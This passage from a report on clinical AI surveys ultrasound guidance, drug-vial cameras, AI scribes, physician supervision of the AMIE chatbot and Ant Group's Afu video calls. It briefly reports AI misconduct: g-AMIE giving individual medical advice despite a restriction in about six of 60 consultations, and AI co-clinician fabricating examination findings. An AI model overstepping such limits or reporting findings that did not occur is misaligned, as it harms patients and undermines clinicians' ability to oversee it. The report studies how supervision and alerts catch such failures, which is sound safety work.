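*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice systems for this kind of failure, one from OpenAI, one from Google and two from Alibaba. The researchers wrote calls in which the caller's words and tone of voice called for different decisions. In one, the systems played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call as routine in all five attempts. In another, the systems played a bank officer and approved 19 of 20 transfers that the customer authorised in a frightened voice.

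Three of the four systems usually answered correctly when the researchers played them the same opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed or frightened. They could recognise the emotion but didn't use it when they made the decision.

Telling the systems not to rely on words alone helped with the frightened customers, 15 of 20 of whom were referred to other staff. It hardly helped with the crying person. The systems mentioned the distress more often but still ended 19 of the 20 calls. The voices were synthetic and there were few calls, but results this uniform are unlikely to be due to chance.

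AMIE's Perception agent deals with part of this problem by recording what it sees and hears, so the other agents can use those observations when deciding what to do. But a person or program still has to act on them. Developers could link the most important observations to required responses. For example, if the Perception agent records laboured breathing, the software could stop the Talker from ending the call until it has asked about breathlessness and given advice on urgent care.

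Tests also need to score whether the system acts on what it notices. In some short scenes, such as one in which a patient suddenly coughs, AMIE could earn credit for mentioning the sign aloud or in its internal reasoning. Its 59% score may therefore include signs that it noticed but never raised with the patient.

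## Single-purpose checks: ultrasound guidance and drug labels

An assistant like AMIE may have to recognise any sign a patient shows, which makes its mistakes hard to predict and count. Some medical tools avoid this problem by doing only one job. For example, one kind of software helps a nurse take a usable ultrasound picture, and a head-mounted camera checks whether the drug in a vial matches the label on a syringe. Neither holds a conversation or diagnoses the patient. Researchers can define precisely what counts as an error for such tools and measure how often it happens, but good results in one setting may not carry over to another.

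### How software guides an ultrasound probe

An ultrasound probe sends sound waves into the body and turns the echoes into a moving picture. A small tilt can make part of the heart disappear from view, so operators normally need long training. In February 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without that training to scan the heart. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance* (2020), the software learned from scans by trained operators and from the ideal probe position for each of ten standard views. A scan works like this:

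1. The nurse chooses a view and places the probe on the patient's chest.
2. The software estimates from the live picture how far the probe is from the ideal position and angle.
3. It tells the nurse how to move the probe, for example by rotating it.
4. A meter on the screen shows the expected quality of the picture.
5. When the software predicts that the quality is good enough for diagnosis, it records a short clip automatically. If that never happens, the nurse can save the best clip so far.
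6. A qualified professional interprets the clips later.

Bad guidance does limited harm here. If an instruction moves the probe the wrong way, the picture usually gets worse and the nurse can try again. The main risks the FDA lists are delay, a longer examination and unnecessary further procedures. A successor, Cardiac Guidance, which Innolitics (2025) lists as cleared in January 2025, has the same features.

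### Good pictures in hospitals, fewer in rural clinics

The FDA based its decision mainly on a study of eight nurses with no scanning experience. After five to six hours of training, each scanned 30 patients with the software. Five cardiologists judged 98.8% of the 240 scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and to check for fluid around the heart. They judged 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle.

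These figures describe whole examinations, in which one good view can make up for a bad one. Individual views were usable in 59% to 93% of cases, or 78% on average. The software recorded 46% of the clips automatically, and 94% of those were usable. For the rest, the software never rated the picture good enough, so the nurses recorded the clips themselves. Assuming they saved a clip for nearly every view, about 65% of their clips were usable.

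Trained operators working without the software still did better on a more demanding task. A separate program could estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat from 85.1% of their scans, compared with 65.5% of the nurses' scans.

*Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025) studied 176 adults with shortness of breath at four sites. Nurses, medical assistants and respiratory therapists scanned eight zones of the chest with AI guidance. The software also marked B-lines, bright vertical lines that can indicate fluid in the lungs. Five experts reviewed the scans remotely without knowing who had made them, and judged 173 of the 176 (98.3%) to be of diagnostic quality.

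Ultrasound experts working without AI achieved 96.6%, according to Thom in *AI makes lung ultrasound acquisition easy*, and the difference was not significant. Thom notes that some of the AI group were doctors with ultrasound training and that the average scan took 16.5 minutes, which is long for a patient who is struggling to breathe. Neither this study nor the FDA study had a group of beginners who received a short course but no software, so neither can show how much the AI added. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI guidance for ultrasound, reports that in newer randomised trials of heart scans, the guidance made beginners faster or improved their images.

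A study in rural Australia had much weaker results. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, gave Caption Health's software to six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers, none of whom had scanned a heart before. The ten scanned 181 people in two towns and four remote communities. Views from beside the breastbone were good enough in 72% of patients, and views from near the tip of the heart in 55%. Only 81 patients (45%) had good enough views from both positions.

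Scans counted toward the 45% only if most of the views from both places were usable, so the figure is not directly comparable with the FDA study's 98.8%. Wright and colleagues' success rates were also lower than those in most earlier hospital studies, which they suggest is because their operators had less contact with heart specialists and their patients were more typical of the community. Scans of larger patients were less likely to be complete.

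The researchers also found that doctors and people with more practice got better results, and concluded that operators need longer to learn than hospital studies had suggested. This conclusion is uncertain because the two doctors made 110 of the scans, so the effects of practice and medical training are hard to separate. Neither practice nor training had a clear effect once the researchers accounted for differences between individual operators. They consider the software better suited to occasional use when no trained operator is available than to routinely replacing one.

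A usable image is also only the first step towards a correct diagnosis. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that the 98.8% figure does not measure diagnostic accuracy or the effect on patients' health.

### A camera that compares the vial with the syringe

In an operating room, the clinician often draws a drug from a vial into a labelled syringe before injecting it. In a vial swap, the drug doesn't match the label because the clinician picked up the wrong vial or mislabelled the syringe. Hospitals can use barcodes to catch such errors, but scanning is an extra step that people sometimes forget under pressure.

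In October 2024, researchers in the United States and Uganda published a test of a camera that makes the comparison without any extra step. The clinician wears it on the forehead, tilted down towards the hands. Software identifies the vial and syringe that the clinician is holding and ignores those on the table. Fingers often cover the text, so the software relies on other visual cues, such as the size and shape of the vial, the colour of its cap and the size of the print, according to the University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors*. The software may therefore be least reliable with vials that look alike, which clinicians are also more likely to confuse.

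The researchers filmed 13 clinicians in 17 operating rooms as they drew up drugs 418 times. They reported that the system detected 99.6% of vial swaps (its sensitivity) and flagged no error in 98.8% of correct draws (its specificity). At that stage, the system analysed video but didn't warn anyone. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Develop First AI-Enabled Wearable Camera To Detect Drug Errors* describes the next step as smart glasses that alert the clinician before the injection.

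*Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later prototype that does sound an alarm. The headset has a buzzer and costs about $100. It needs no network connection, which suits Ugandan hospitals with unreliable internet access. Staff at one hospital wore it during eight surgical sessions and found it comfortable.

However, the headset's small processor takes 12 to 26 seconds to analyse each image. If a clinician fills a syringe in 15 seconds, the headset may analyse only one image of it, and the buzzer may sound after the injection. The same kind of model needed about 0.06 seconds per image in a separate evaluation, so a faster processor might remove the delay. The researchers did not measure false alarms or test whether staff would start to ignore the buzzer.

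### Why most of the alarms could be false

Nsumba and colleagues report that the 2024 test contained 253 correct draws and 165 vial swaps. Swaps made up 39% of the test, far more than in any real hospital. If one draw in 1,000 were a swap, 10,000 draws would include 10 swaps, and the camera would almost certainly catch them all. It would also raise a false alarm for 1.2% of the 9,990 correct draws, or about 120 times, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real.

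In general, if p is the share of draws that are swaps, the share of alarms that are real is

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

There is some doubt about which specificity to use, because the reported counts don't fit the percentages. With 165 swaps, missing one gives a sensitivity of 99.4% and missing none gives 100%, so 99.6% is impossible if each draw counts once. The numbers do fit if the groups are the other way round, since 252 out of 253 is 99.6% and 163 out of 165 is 98.8%. Either the counts or the two percentages may have been switched. If it was the percentages, the specificity is 99.6% and false alarms are only a third as common:

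| Share of draws that are swaps | False alarms as a share of all alarms, as reported | The same, if the percentages were switched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 37% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 54% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 98% |

The University of Washington estimates that 5–10% of drugs given involve an error and that about 20% of errors are of the kind the camera looks for. If so, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 drugs given would involve that kind of error, and a large share of the alarms would be real. But the two estimates may cover different groups of drugs, so the rate for injections in operating rooms could be quite different.

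The drug camera's specificity could also be lower in practice. *Exploring AI-assisted cameras to assess use of contact precautions* tested another single-purpose camera, which detects when staff enter the area around a patient's bed. Its specificity was 95% in a simulation laboratory but 84% in a real intensive care room. If the drug camera's specificity fell to 95% and one draw in 1,000 involved a swap, only about one alarm in 50 would be real.

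The camera could still be worth using. A clinician who draws up 50 drugs a day, with one swap per 1,000 draws, would hear about 12 false alarms and one real one in 20 working days. Rechecking the vial and syringe takes a few seconds, and a wrong drug can kill. These alarms are much less of a burden than the cooking assistants' frequent interruptions. But they help only if the clinician still looks carefully after a dozen false alarms, and nobody has tested that with this camera.

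### Smart glasses for medication records

A camera can also help an AI scribe record which medicines a patient takes. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) at Flinders University in Australia tested this in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. Ten pharmacists recorded 110 simulated interviews through Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. The researchers used ten recordings to refine the instructions for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other 100 to test it.

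The test covered documentation, not live guidance. The researchers uploaded each recording after the interview, and the scribe didn't advise the pharmacist or the patient.

The scribe filled in 98% of 2,160 items correctly with video and sound, compared with 81% with sound alone. Most of the improvement came from details printed on the packaging that nobody read aloud. Accuracy for the strength and form of a medicine rose from 28% to 97%. Accuracy for the reasons for taking each medicine was 99% with or without video.

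| Errors in 2,160 items | Sound only | Video and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 358 | 10 |
| Wrong information | 52 | 36 |
| Total | 410 | 46 |

Video nearly eliminated the gaps, but the fall in wrong entries was not statistically significant. Wrong entries are harder to notice, because a pharmacist can see that a field is empty, but a wrong entry looks like any other. Gaps made up 87% of the errors with sound alone, while 78% of the errors with video were wrong entries, about one for every three interviews. The scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, and it confused a 145 mg tablet with a 160 mg one.

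Menz and colleagues made these errors easier to catch by having the scribe supply images of the packaging and a transcript with each record. A pharmacist can check "160 mg" against the picture of the box in a few seconds. The AI co-clinician researchers similarly proposed linking each finding to a moment in the recording.

The comparison probably makes video look somewhat better than it is. The researchers refined the scribe's instructions using video recordings but didn't refine them for sound alone. The labels were also new, the lighting was good, and every medicine was available to film. A real patient may leave a medicine at home, and the camera can't show that it is missing.

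### What a narrow task makes safer

A narrow task has a clear stopping point. Ultrasound guidance for a view can end when the picture is good enough, and the drug check has to finish before the injection. An open-ended assistant has to decide when it has asked and examined enough. AI co-clinician ended the consultation about unstable angina too early.

Having a single purpose also makes human checking more practical. A cardiologist who reads an ultrasound clip sees the same picture the software assessed, and a clinician who hears the drug alarm can look at the vial. But a cardiologist can't find a problem in a part of the heart the nurse didn't capture.

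Most possible errors fall outside a single-purpose check. If the University of Washington's estimate is right, a perfect vial check would prevent at most a fifth of drug errors. It can't detect an excessive dose or a patient's allergy to the drug. It also doesn't detect a syringe swap, in which the clinician fills and labels a syringe correctly but then injects the wrong one. Detecting a swap would require information about which drug the clinician intended to give. In ultrasound, Wright and colleagues note that current AI systems don't guide Doppler imaging, which shows blood flow and helps doctors assess leaking valves.

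Developers may widen the task to fill such gaps. In AuntMinnie's *AI guidance leads to better LUS image acquisition by novice users*, Baloescu says future research aims to combine guidance with software that detects lung disease. Each added task needs its own test, because software that recognises a good image may still misread it. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Pneumothorax Detection Via Novice-Acquired Ultrasound*, beginners with little or no instruction used software that looked for a sign of a collapsed lung, and it was only moderately accurate at recognising that sign. If clinics relied on such a result without an expert's review, they would also lose the check that makes the guidance software relatively safe.

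Users can also misinterpret the lack of a warning from a narrow tool. If the drug camera gives no warning, the vial and syringe may match, or the software may not recognise the drug, since the researchers trained it on only some medicines. A safer design would use one signal for a confirmed match and another for a drug it can't check, so the clinician knows when to scan the barcode.

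## Supervision during the conversation: doctors, dispatchers and safety alerts

A conversation between an AI system and a patient is harder to check than a drug label, because the system's mistake may be failing to ask a question. In some projects, a doctor watches the AI as it talks to patients, or approves its advice afterwards. In others, software monitors the work of clinicians or emergency dispatchers and alerts them to possible mistakes. Live supervision can catch errors before they do harm, but it takes a lot of doctors' time, and nobody has measured well how many errors the supervisors miss.

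### A doctor watching every chat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMIE interviewed real patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, patients who had booked an urgent appointment for a single problem typed answers to AMIE's questions at home, up to five days before the visit. AMIE then summarised their answers, invited corrections and listed possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician. It had no camera or microphone, so it was not fully a live assistant.

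One of seven internal medicine physicians watched each chat on a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The supervisor kept their own camera and microphone off, and had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else,
- significant distress caused by the conversation with the AI,
- a potential for clinical harm, or
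- a request from the patient to stop.

After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. A different clinician saw the patient at the appointment and was meant to read the transcript and a summary first.

One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them went on to their appointment. The supervisors never stopped a chat under the four rules. The March 2026 preprint lists three occasions when they spoke up. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

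The version published in *The Lancet* in October lists one false statement and five clinical clarifications, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Supervisors may therefore have corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026) reports that one of the clarifications came after AMIE mentioned cancer as a possible diagnosis.

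The wrong date of the operation is a typical mistake. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians reviewed the false statements that remained after models had reasoned step by step, and attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge. The patient could have spotted the wrong date without help, but few patients would know that AMIE should have asked more about a possible emergency or told them when to go to hospital.

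A large experiment supports the view that patients are a weak check on AI advice. Nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and what to do, some with a chatbot and some with ordinary sources such as web searches. The chatbot users made no better decisions than the others, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). The chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations, and users had trouble telling them apart. An app that offers a doctor's review only when the user asks for one relies on the user's ability to recognize poor advice.

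There were also limits to what the supervisors in Boston could catch. Eight weeks after the appointments, doctors reviewed the patients' records to establish each final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients, and had put it first for 55. The supervisors could hardly have caught every error, since they saw only what the patients had typed, and some diagnoses depended on later tests.

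The appointment gave clinicians a second opportunity to catch mistakes, but in 16 of the 60 visits for which they returned surveys, they reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's report beforehand.

### What zero stops can and can't show

Seeing no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3%, because even at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so a 3% rate would have meant about 40 chats needing a stop if every patient had used AMIE.

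The rate could be higher without the study's screening. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health problems, and the clinic had already directed emergencies elsewhere. Even so, 2 of the 114 people who started a chat had an excluded problem, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Both wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded at booking. A service that relied on screening instead of supervision would meet such patients too. None of the participants needed to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would send someone who did.

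The patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead a model into unsafe answers. Adam Rodman, who led the study, said that none of the patients would have trusted the chatbot without a real doctor behind it, according to Portfolio.

The absence of stopped chats could also mean that the supervisors weren't paying attention. However, independent physicians later read every transcript and found few faults, so the supervisors probably didn't miss many dangerous exchanges. A direct test would be to plant known errors in chats with actors and record how many the supervisors catch and how quickly.

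The study covered one clinic and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats improved care or saved time. Clinicians who had read AMIE's report found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, but that is their impression. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the clinician in one case rated the chat as somewhat harmful, out of concern that the mention of lymphoma had made the patient anxious. Alphabet funded the study, and two of its leaders, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it doesn't support claims about efficacy. Google has since begun a nationwide US trial comparing AI-supported visits with ordinary ones.

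### Approving the advice before the patient sees it

A doctor who reviews the AI's advice later doesn't have to be available during the chat. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, that works in this way:

1. One agent interviews the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment.
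2. A second agent checks every reply for such advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply up to three times if necessary.
3. A third agent writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps.
4. A physician reads the note next to the full transcript and edits either document. They then send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation instead.

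The researchers tested this with actors in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians did not know who had done each interview.

The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their edits did not reliably improve the diagnoses, which got better in 4 of the 60 scenarios, got worse in 13 and stayed about as good in 43. Independent physicians rated the reviewers' final decisions favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases, often because they disagreed with the editing.

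Automation bias can't explain the high acceptance rate, because the reviewers didn't know which notes came from the AI. They also accepted exactly the same share of messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They may have been too ready to approve any well-written note, or most of the messages may have been good enough to send. In a real clinic, the doctor would know that the AI wrote the note and might then trust it either more or less.

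Delayed approval has two weaknesses. First, the AI may still give advice during the interview. Independent physicians judged that g-AMIE had kept to the restriction on individual advice in 90% of consultations, so in about six of the 60, the patient received advice that no doctor had approved. Second, the interview may miss information that the reviewer needs. g-AMIE covered only 64% of the red flags in the scenarios, though this was more than either human group covered. If a question wasn't asked, the reviewer has to notice the omission and arrange a follow-up.

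The reviews took physicians about 40% less time than full consultations by text, though the consultation times came from an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review would take about 12, so a physician could handle five patients an hour instead of three. The Boston arrangement used more physician time than ordinary care, because one doctor watched the chat and another clinician saw the patient afterwards.

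Some services fall in between. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, whose replies a physician has to rate within 15 minutes. That is quick enough to correct advice about a rash but may be too slow if the chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest.

### An AI that checks the clinicians

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, the roles are reversed, with a clinician treating the patient and an AI system looking for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes how the tool, AI Consult, developed. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to ask for feedback. This helps only when a clinician already has doubts, and many mistakes happen when they have none. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run in the background and check the electronic record at key points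 in the visit, such as when the clinician enters the vital signs and main complaint, or the history and examination.

The result appears as a coloured signal. Green means the software has found no problem. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician has to read the explanation before continuing but can still disagree and treat the patient as planned.

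The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with those who did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

At first, the software's last signal was still red in roughly 35–40% of visits, meaning that clinicians had left a warning unresolved. After Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, the share fell to about 20% in the group with AI Consult, but it stayed near 40% in the other group, where the software ran without showing its signals. The software was much the same throughout, so the encouragement probably made a large difference.

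The fall in red signals is weaker evidence of better care than the independent ratings, because clinicians may have learned what to write to turn the signal green. But the physicians who gave the ratings also relied on written records, and a clinician who always took patients' temperatures will seem more thorough once the software prompts them to write the temperatures down. The study found no significant difference in how patients fared afterwards, so it shows that alerts can change what clinicians do and record, but not yet that they help patients recover better.

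### Software that listened to emergency calls

An older Danish trial shows how software can recognise an emergency well and still make little difference. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher who takes the emergency call has to recognise this quickly so that they can tell the caller to start chest compressions. Software in Copenhagen listened to the calls, turned the speech into text and judged whether it described a cardiac arrest. It gave no reasons for its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

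In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 5,242 calls that the software had flagged as possible cardiac arrests, so that dispatchers saw an alert in about half of them. The software alone recognised 85.0% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts. But among the flagged calls, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one, which was not a significant difference.

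| Flagged calls | With an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 | 304 |
| Arrests the dispatcher missed | 22 | 32 |

The software mostly flagged arrests that the dispatchers would have recognised anyway, so even perfect use of the alerts could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points. The measured gain was 2.6 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect.

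False alarms are another likely reason. Only 654 of the 5,242 flagged calls, or one in eight, were cardiac arrests. A dispatcher who had already decided that the patient had fainted would usually have been right to disagree with the software, and without an explanation they couldn't tell which alerts to take seriously.

Newer evidence from hospital wards is more encouraging. Eleven New Jersey hospitals use software that recalculates every 15 minutes how likely each patient is to deteriorate. When a patient enters the highest-risk category, the software alerts a rapid response team to assess them. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the software was introduced. The teams were called out in 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%.

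The study compared patients before and after the change and was not a randomised trial, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. But the alert system avoids two of the problems in Copenhagen. The alert goes to people who have not yet formed an opinion about the patient, and they have time to go to the bedside and check.

### Who can stop what

| Arrangement | Who checks | Time to act | What the checker can stop |
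|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision in Boston | A physician watches the AI | Until the patient acts on a message | The chat, but not a message the patient has already read |
| Delayed approval | A physician reviews the AI's note and plan | As long as the patient can safely wait | The diagnosis and plan, but not advice that slipped out in the interview |
| AI Consult in Nairobi | Software reviews the clinician's record | Usually until the patient leaves | Nothing on its own, though a red signal makes the clinician read the warning |
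| Emergency calls in Copenhagen | Software listens to the caller and dispatcher | Seconds to a few minutes | Nothing, because the dispatcher decides |

In the first two arrangements a person can block the AI, while in the other two the software can only advise a person, who can ignore the advice. This works less well when time is short. A clinician in Nairobi can read an explanation and ask the patient another question, but a dispatcher has to keep talking to a frightened caller while deciding whether to believe the alert.

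People can also fail in opposite ways. Automation bias leads them to accept too much, while alert fatigue leads them to dismiss real alerts because they have seen so many false or unimportant ones. The same doctor may do both in one day, approving fluent drafts after a glance and clicking away warnings.

The harm from automation bias depends on how often the AI is wrong. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports an older study in which 7% of AI-written replies to patients' messages would have been unsafe without editing. At that rate, a doctor who reviews 50 drafts a day will see three or four unsafe ones. If they catch 80% of these, about two unsafe replies will reach patients every three days. A better model writes fewer unsafe drafts, but it may also make the doctor less watchful, because nearly every draft is fine.

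For alerts, a simple rule says when it is worth stopping to look. If p is the share of alerts that are real, B the benefit of acting on a real one and c the cost of checking, a check is worthwhile when

pB > c

In Copenhagen p was about one in eight, so checking an alert was worthwhile if catching a missed cardiac arrest mattered more than eight times as much as the trouble of asking another question, such as whether the patient was breathing normally. Catching an arrest clearly matters more than that, so a dispatcher who ignores such alerts is making a mistake. The mistake is understandable, because ignoring an alert does no harm about seven times out of eight.

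AI Consult's colours are one way to limit alert fatigue, because clinicians have to stop only for red. This works as long as red alerts are rare and usually right. When more than a third of visits end with an unresolved red alert, it is hard to tell whether clinicians are ignoring good warnings or the software is giving too many poor ones. Penda could find out by having independent physicians judge a random sample of the warnings that clinicians overrode.

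### How many conversations one doctor can follow

In Boston each supervisor watched one chat at a time. The supervisors who gave interviews described their role as mostly observing, which suggests that they could have handled more. Suppose that

- a text chat grows by W words a minute, counting both sides,
- the supervisor reads R words a minute,
- they lose s seconds a minute per chat remembering which patient is which, and
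- they spend at most a share u of their time reading, which leaves the rest for thinking and stepping in.

The number of chats they can follow is then

N = 60u / (60W/R + s)

With W = 50, R = 240, s = 5 and u = 0.7, each chat takes 17.5 seconds of every minute, and the supervisor has 42 seconds available. They can follow two chats, since three would take 52.5 seconds. If patients type slowly and each chat grows by only 25 words a minute, the supervisor can follow three. These inputs are guesses, but no plausible values would let one doctor read every word of ten chats.

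Spoken calls are worse. People talk at about 150 words a minute, so even reading a transcript takes 37.5 seconds of every minute. One call nearly fills the 42 seconds available, and two would take 75 seconds a minute, which is impossible. Listening doesn't help, because hardly anyone can follow two conversations at once. **One supervisor can follow one live call.**

A service could cover more patients by having software choose which conversations a doctor looks at. If chats last 20 minutes, the software flags one in five, and each flag takes 3 minutes to handle, then a doctor who spends 70% of their time on flags could cover about 23 chats at once (0.7 × 20 / (0.2 × 3)). But the doctor would not see dangerous chats that the software failed to flag.

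The AI's confidence would be a poor basis for choosing. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy and grew during its chats whether or not its diagnosis was right. A separate program could look for specific events, such as any mention of chest pain, self-harm or pregnancy. This would have flagged the two patients in Boston whose real concern differed from the one on record, provided they mentioned that concern in words the program recognised.

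### Why speech and video are harder to supervise

The patients in Boston typed to AMIE to prepare for an appointment up to five days away, so the supervisor could usually correct a mistake after the chat, before it caused any harm. A live assistant that guides a physical examination leaves much less time for correction. If it tells a patient with a neck injury to turn their head, the supervisor and the patient hear the instruction at the same time. A supervisor who needs 2 seconds to recognise the danger and 2 more to switch on the microphone will probably speak after the patient has turned their head.

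Approving each sentence in advance would prevent this but make the conversation too slow. A 40-word reply takes about 10 seconds to read, so the video version of AMIE would take nearly 13 seconds to answer instead of 2.6. Software such as g-AMIE's second agent can check text faster than a person, but a full-duplex system that composes its speech as it talks may say half a sentence before the whole sentence is available to check.

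In a video consultation, the supervising doctor has to watch the patient as well as the transcript. To catch a fabricated finding, such as those AI co-clinician reported in simulated consultations, the doctor needs to know what the patient actually did on camera. They may miss a movement while reading or a wrong word while watching, and if they replay the last 20 seconds to check, they fall 20 seconds behind. The transcript also leaves out tone of voice and what the picture shows, such as a patient holding on to a chair while saying "I'm fine."

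Developers could make supervision easier by having supervisors check the system's plans instead of its sentences. AMIE's Planner already sets goals in text, and these goals change more slowly than the conversation. If the next goal were a balance test, the software could show it to the supervisor and wait for approval before starting it. The supervisor could read "standing balance test" in a second or two and decide whether it was safe.

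## Release to the public: Ant Group's Afu and the rules for medical guidance

On November 23, 2026, the Chinese company Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, added AI video calls to its health app Afu. The user talks to the AI, and a doctor joins only if the user asks for one. Afu has 150 million users, so doctors can't watch every conversation as they can in a study of a hundred patients. Ant's announcement did not include an error rate. In the United States and the European Union, a service like this would probably count as a medical device. In China, how the rules apply depends largely on whether its answers amount to a diagnosis.

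### A video call that starts with the AI

In one of Ant's examples, reported by Exame (2026), a person shows the camera an irritated patch of skin, and the AI notes where it is and asks whether it hurts or itches. IT之家's launch report, *蚂蚁阿福宣布全新升级*, describes other uses. People can show the AI a medicine box or a test report. It listens to coughs, snoring and wheezing, and asks how long they have lasted. It guides someone with a sore shoulder through raising an arm and slowly lowering it, then considers the range of movement and where it hurts. It can also use readings from a glucose monitor or smartwatch.

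Users who still have doubts can tap a button to bring a doctor into the call. Exame reports that this human review covers 16 medical specialties.

Afu, also known as AQ, has grown quickly. In December 2025 Ant Group reported that the app answered more than 5 million health questions a day. By September 2026 it had 150 million users, and it now receives nearly 20 million questions a day. These figures cover the whole app and predate video calls, so they don't show how many people will use that feature.

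They do help explain why a doctor joins only on request. If a doctor needed one minute to review each answer and worked eight hours a day, reviewing 20 million answers a day would take about 42,000 doctors. That is about one in seven of the 300,000 or so doctors in Afu's network, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国のネット大手が｢AI医師｣サービスに続々参入*. Reviewing video calls would take longer. At Future Doctor, another Chinese platform, human doctors review everything the AI produces, according to UDN's *上海醫院「AI初判皮膚問題+醫師把關」實測…逾9成一致*.

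### What Ant has not published

Exame lists several gaps in the announcement. Ant did not give the video calls' error rate or say how well they work in different lighting and on different skin tones. It did not explain when the AI tells people to seek care and when it leaves that decision to them. It also presented no independent clinical validation of the video feature.

The closest published evidence is on an older feature that assesses photos of skin. UDN describes a test at Shanghai Changzheng Hospital in which 100 patients waiting to see a dermatologist first consulted Afu. Afu's assessment broadly agreed with the dermatologist's in more than 90% of cases. In a separate trial of the app, another dermatologist submitted a photo of a lesion easily confused with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The app warned of a possible serious problem and advised seeing a doctor.

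These results are encouraging for common conditions, but Afu could have a high rate of agreement and still miss rare, dangerous ones. If 2 of the 100 patients had needed urgent care and Afu had missed both, it could still have agreed with the dermatologist 98% of the time. To be reasonably confident that Afu misses fewer than 1% of dangerous rashes, testers would need about 300 dangerous cases with no misses (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

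AMIE's strong results in simulated video consultations don't fill this gap, because that trial left out skin diseases.

### A rash that has grown since the morning

Suppose a man calls Afu one evening and points his phone at a red patch on his shin. Afu asks whether it itches or hurts. He says it is sore and has spread since the morning. Afu tells him it looks like a reaction to an insect bite, recommends a cream and advises him to see a doctor if it hasn't improved in three days.

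In fact, he has cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the deeper skin. He has also been shivering since lunch, but he doesn't connect this with his leg, and the AI doesn't ask about fever. A spreading infection with fever needs a doctor's attention that day.

The camera shows only where the redness is now, so the AI has to rely on the man's statement that it has spread, unless he drew around the edge in the morning or has an earlier photo. Poor lighting can change how red the patch looks, and redness is harder to see on darker skin.

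The option of calling a doctor probably won't help either, because the man has just heard a plausible explanation and has no reason to doubt it.

### China: advice or diagnosis?

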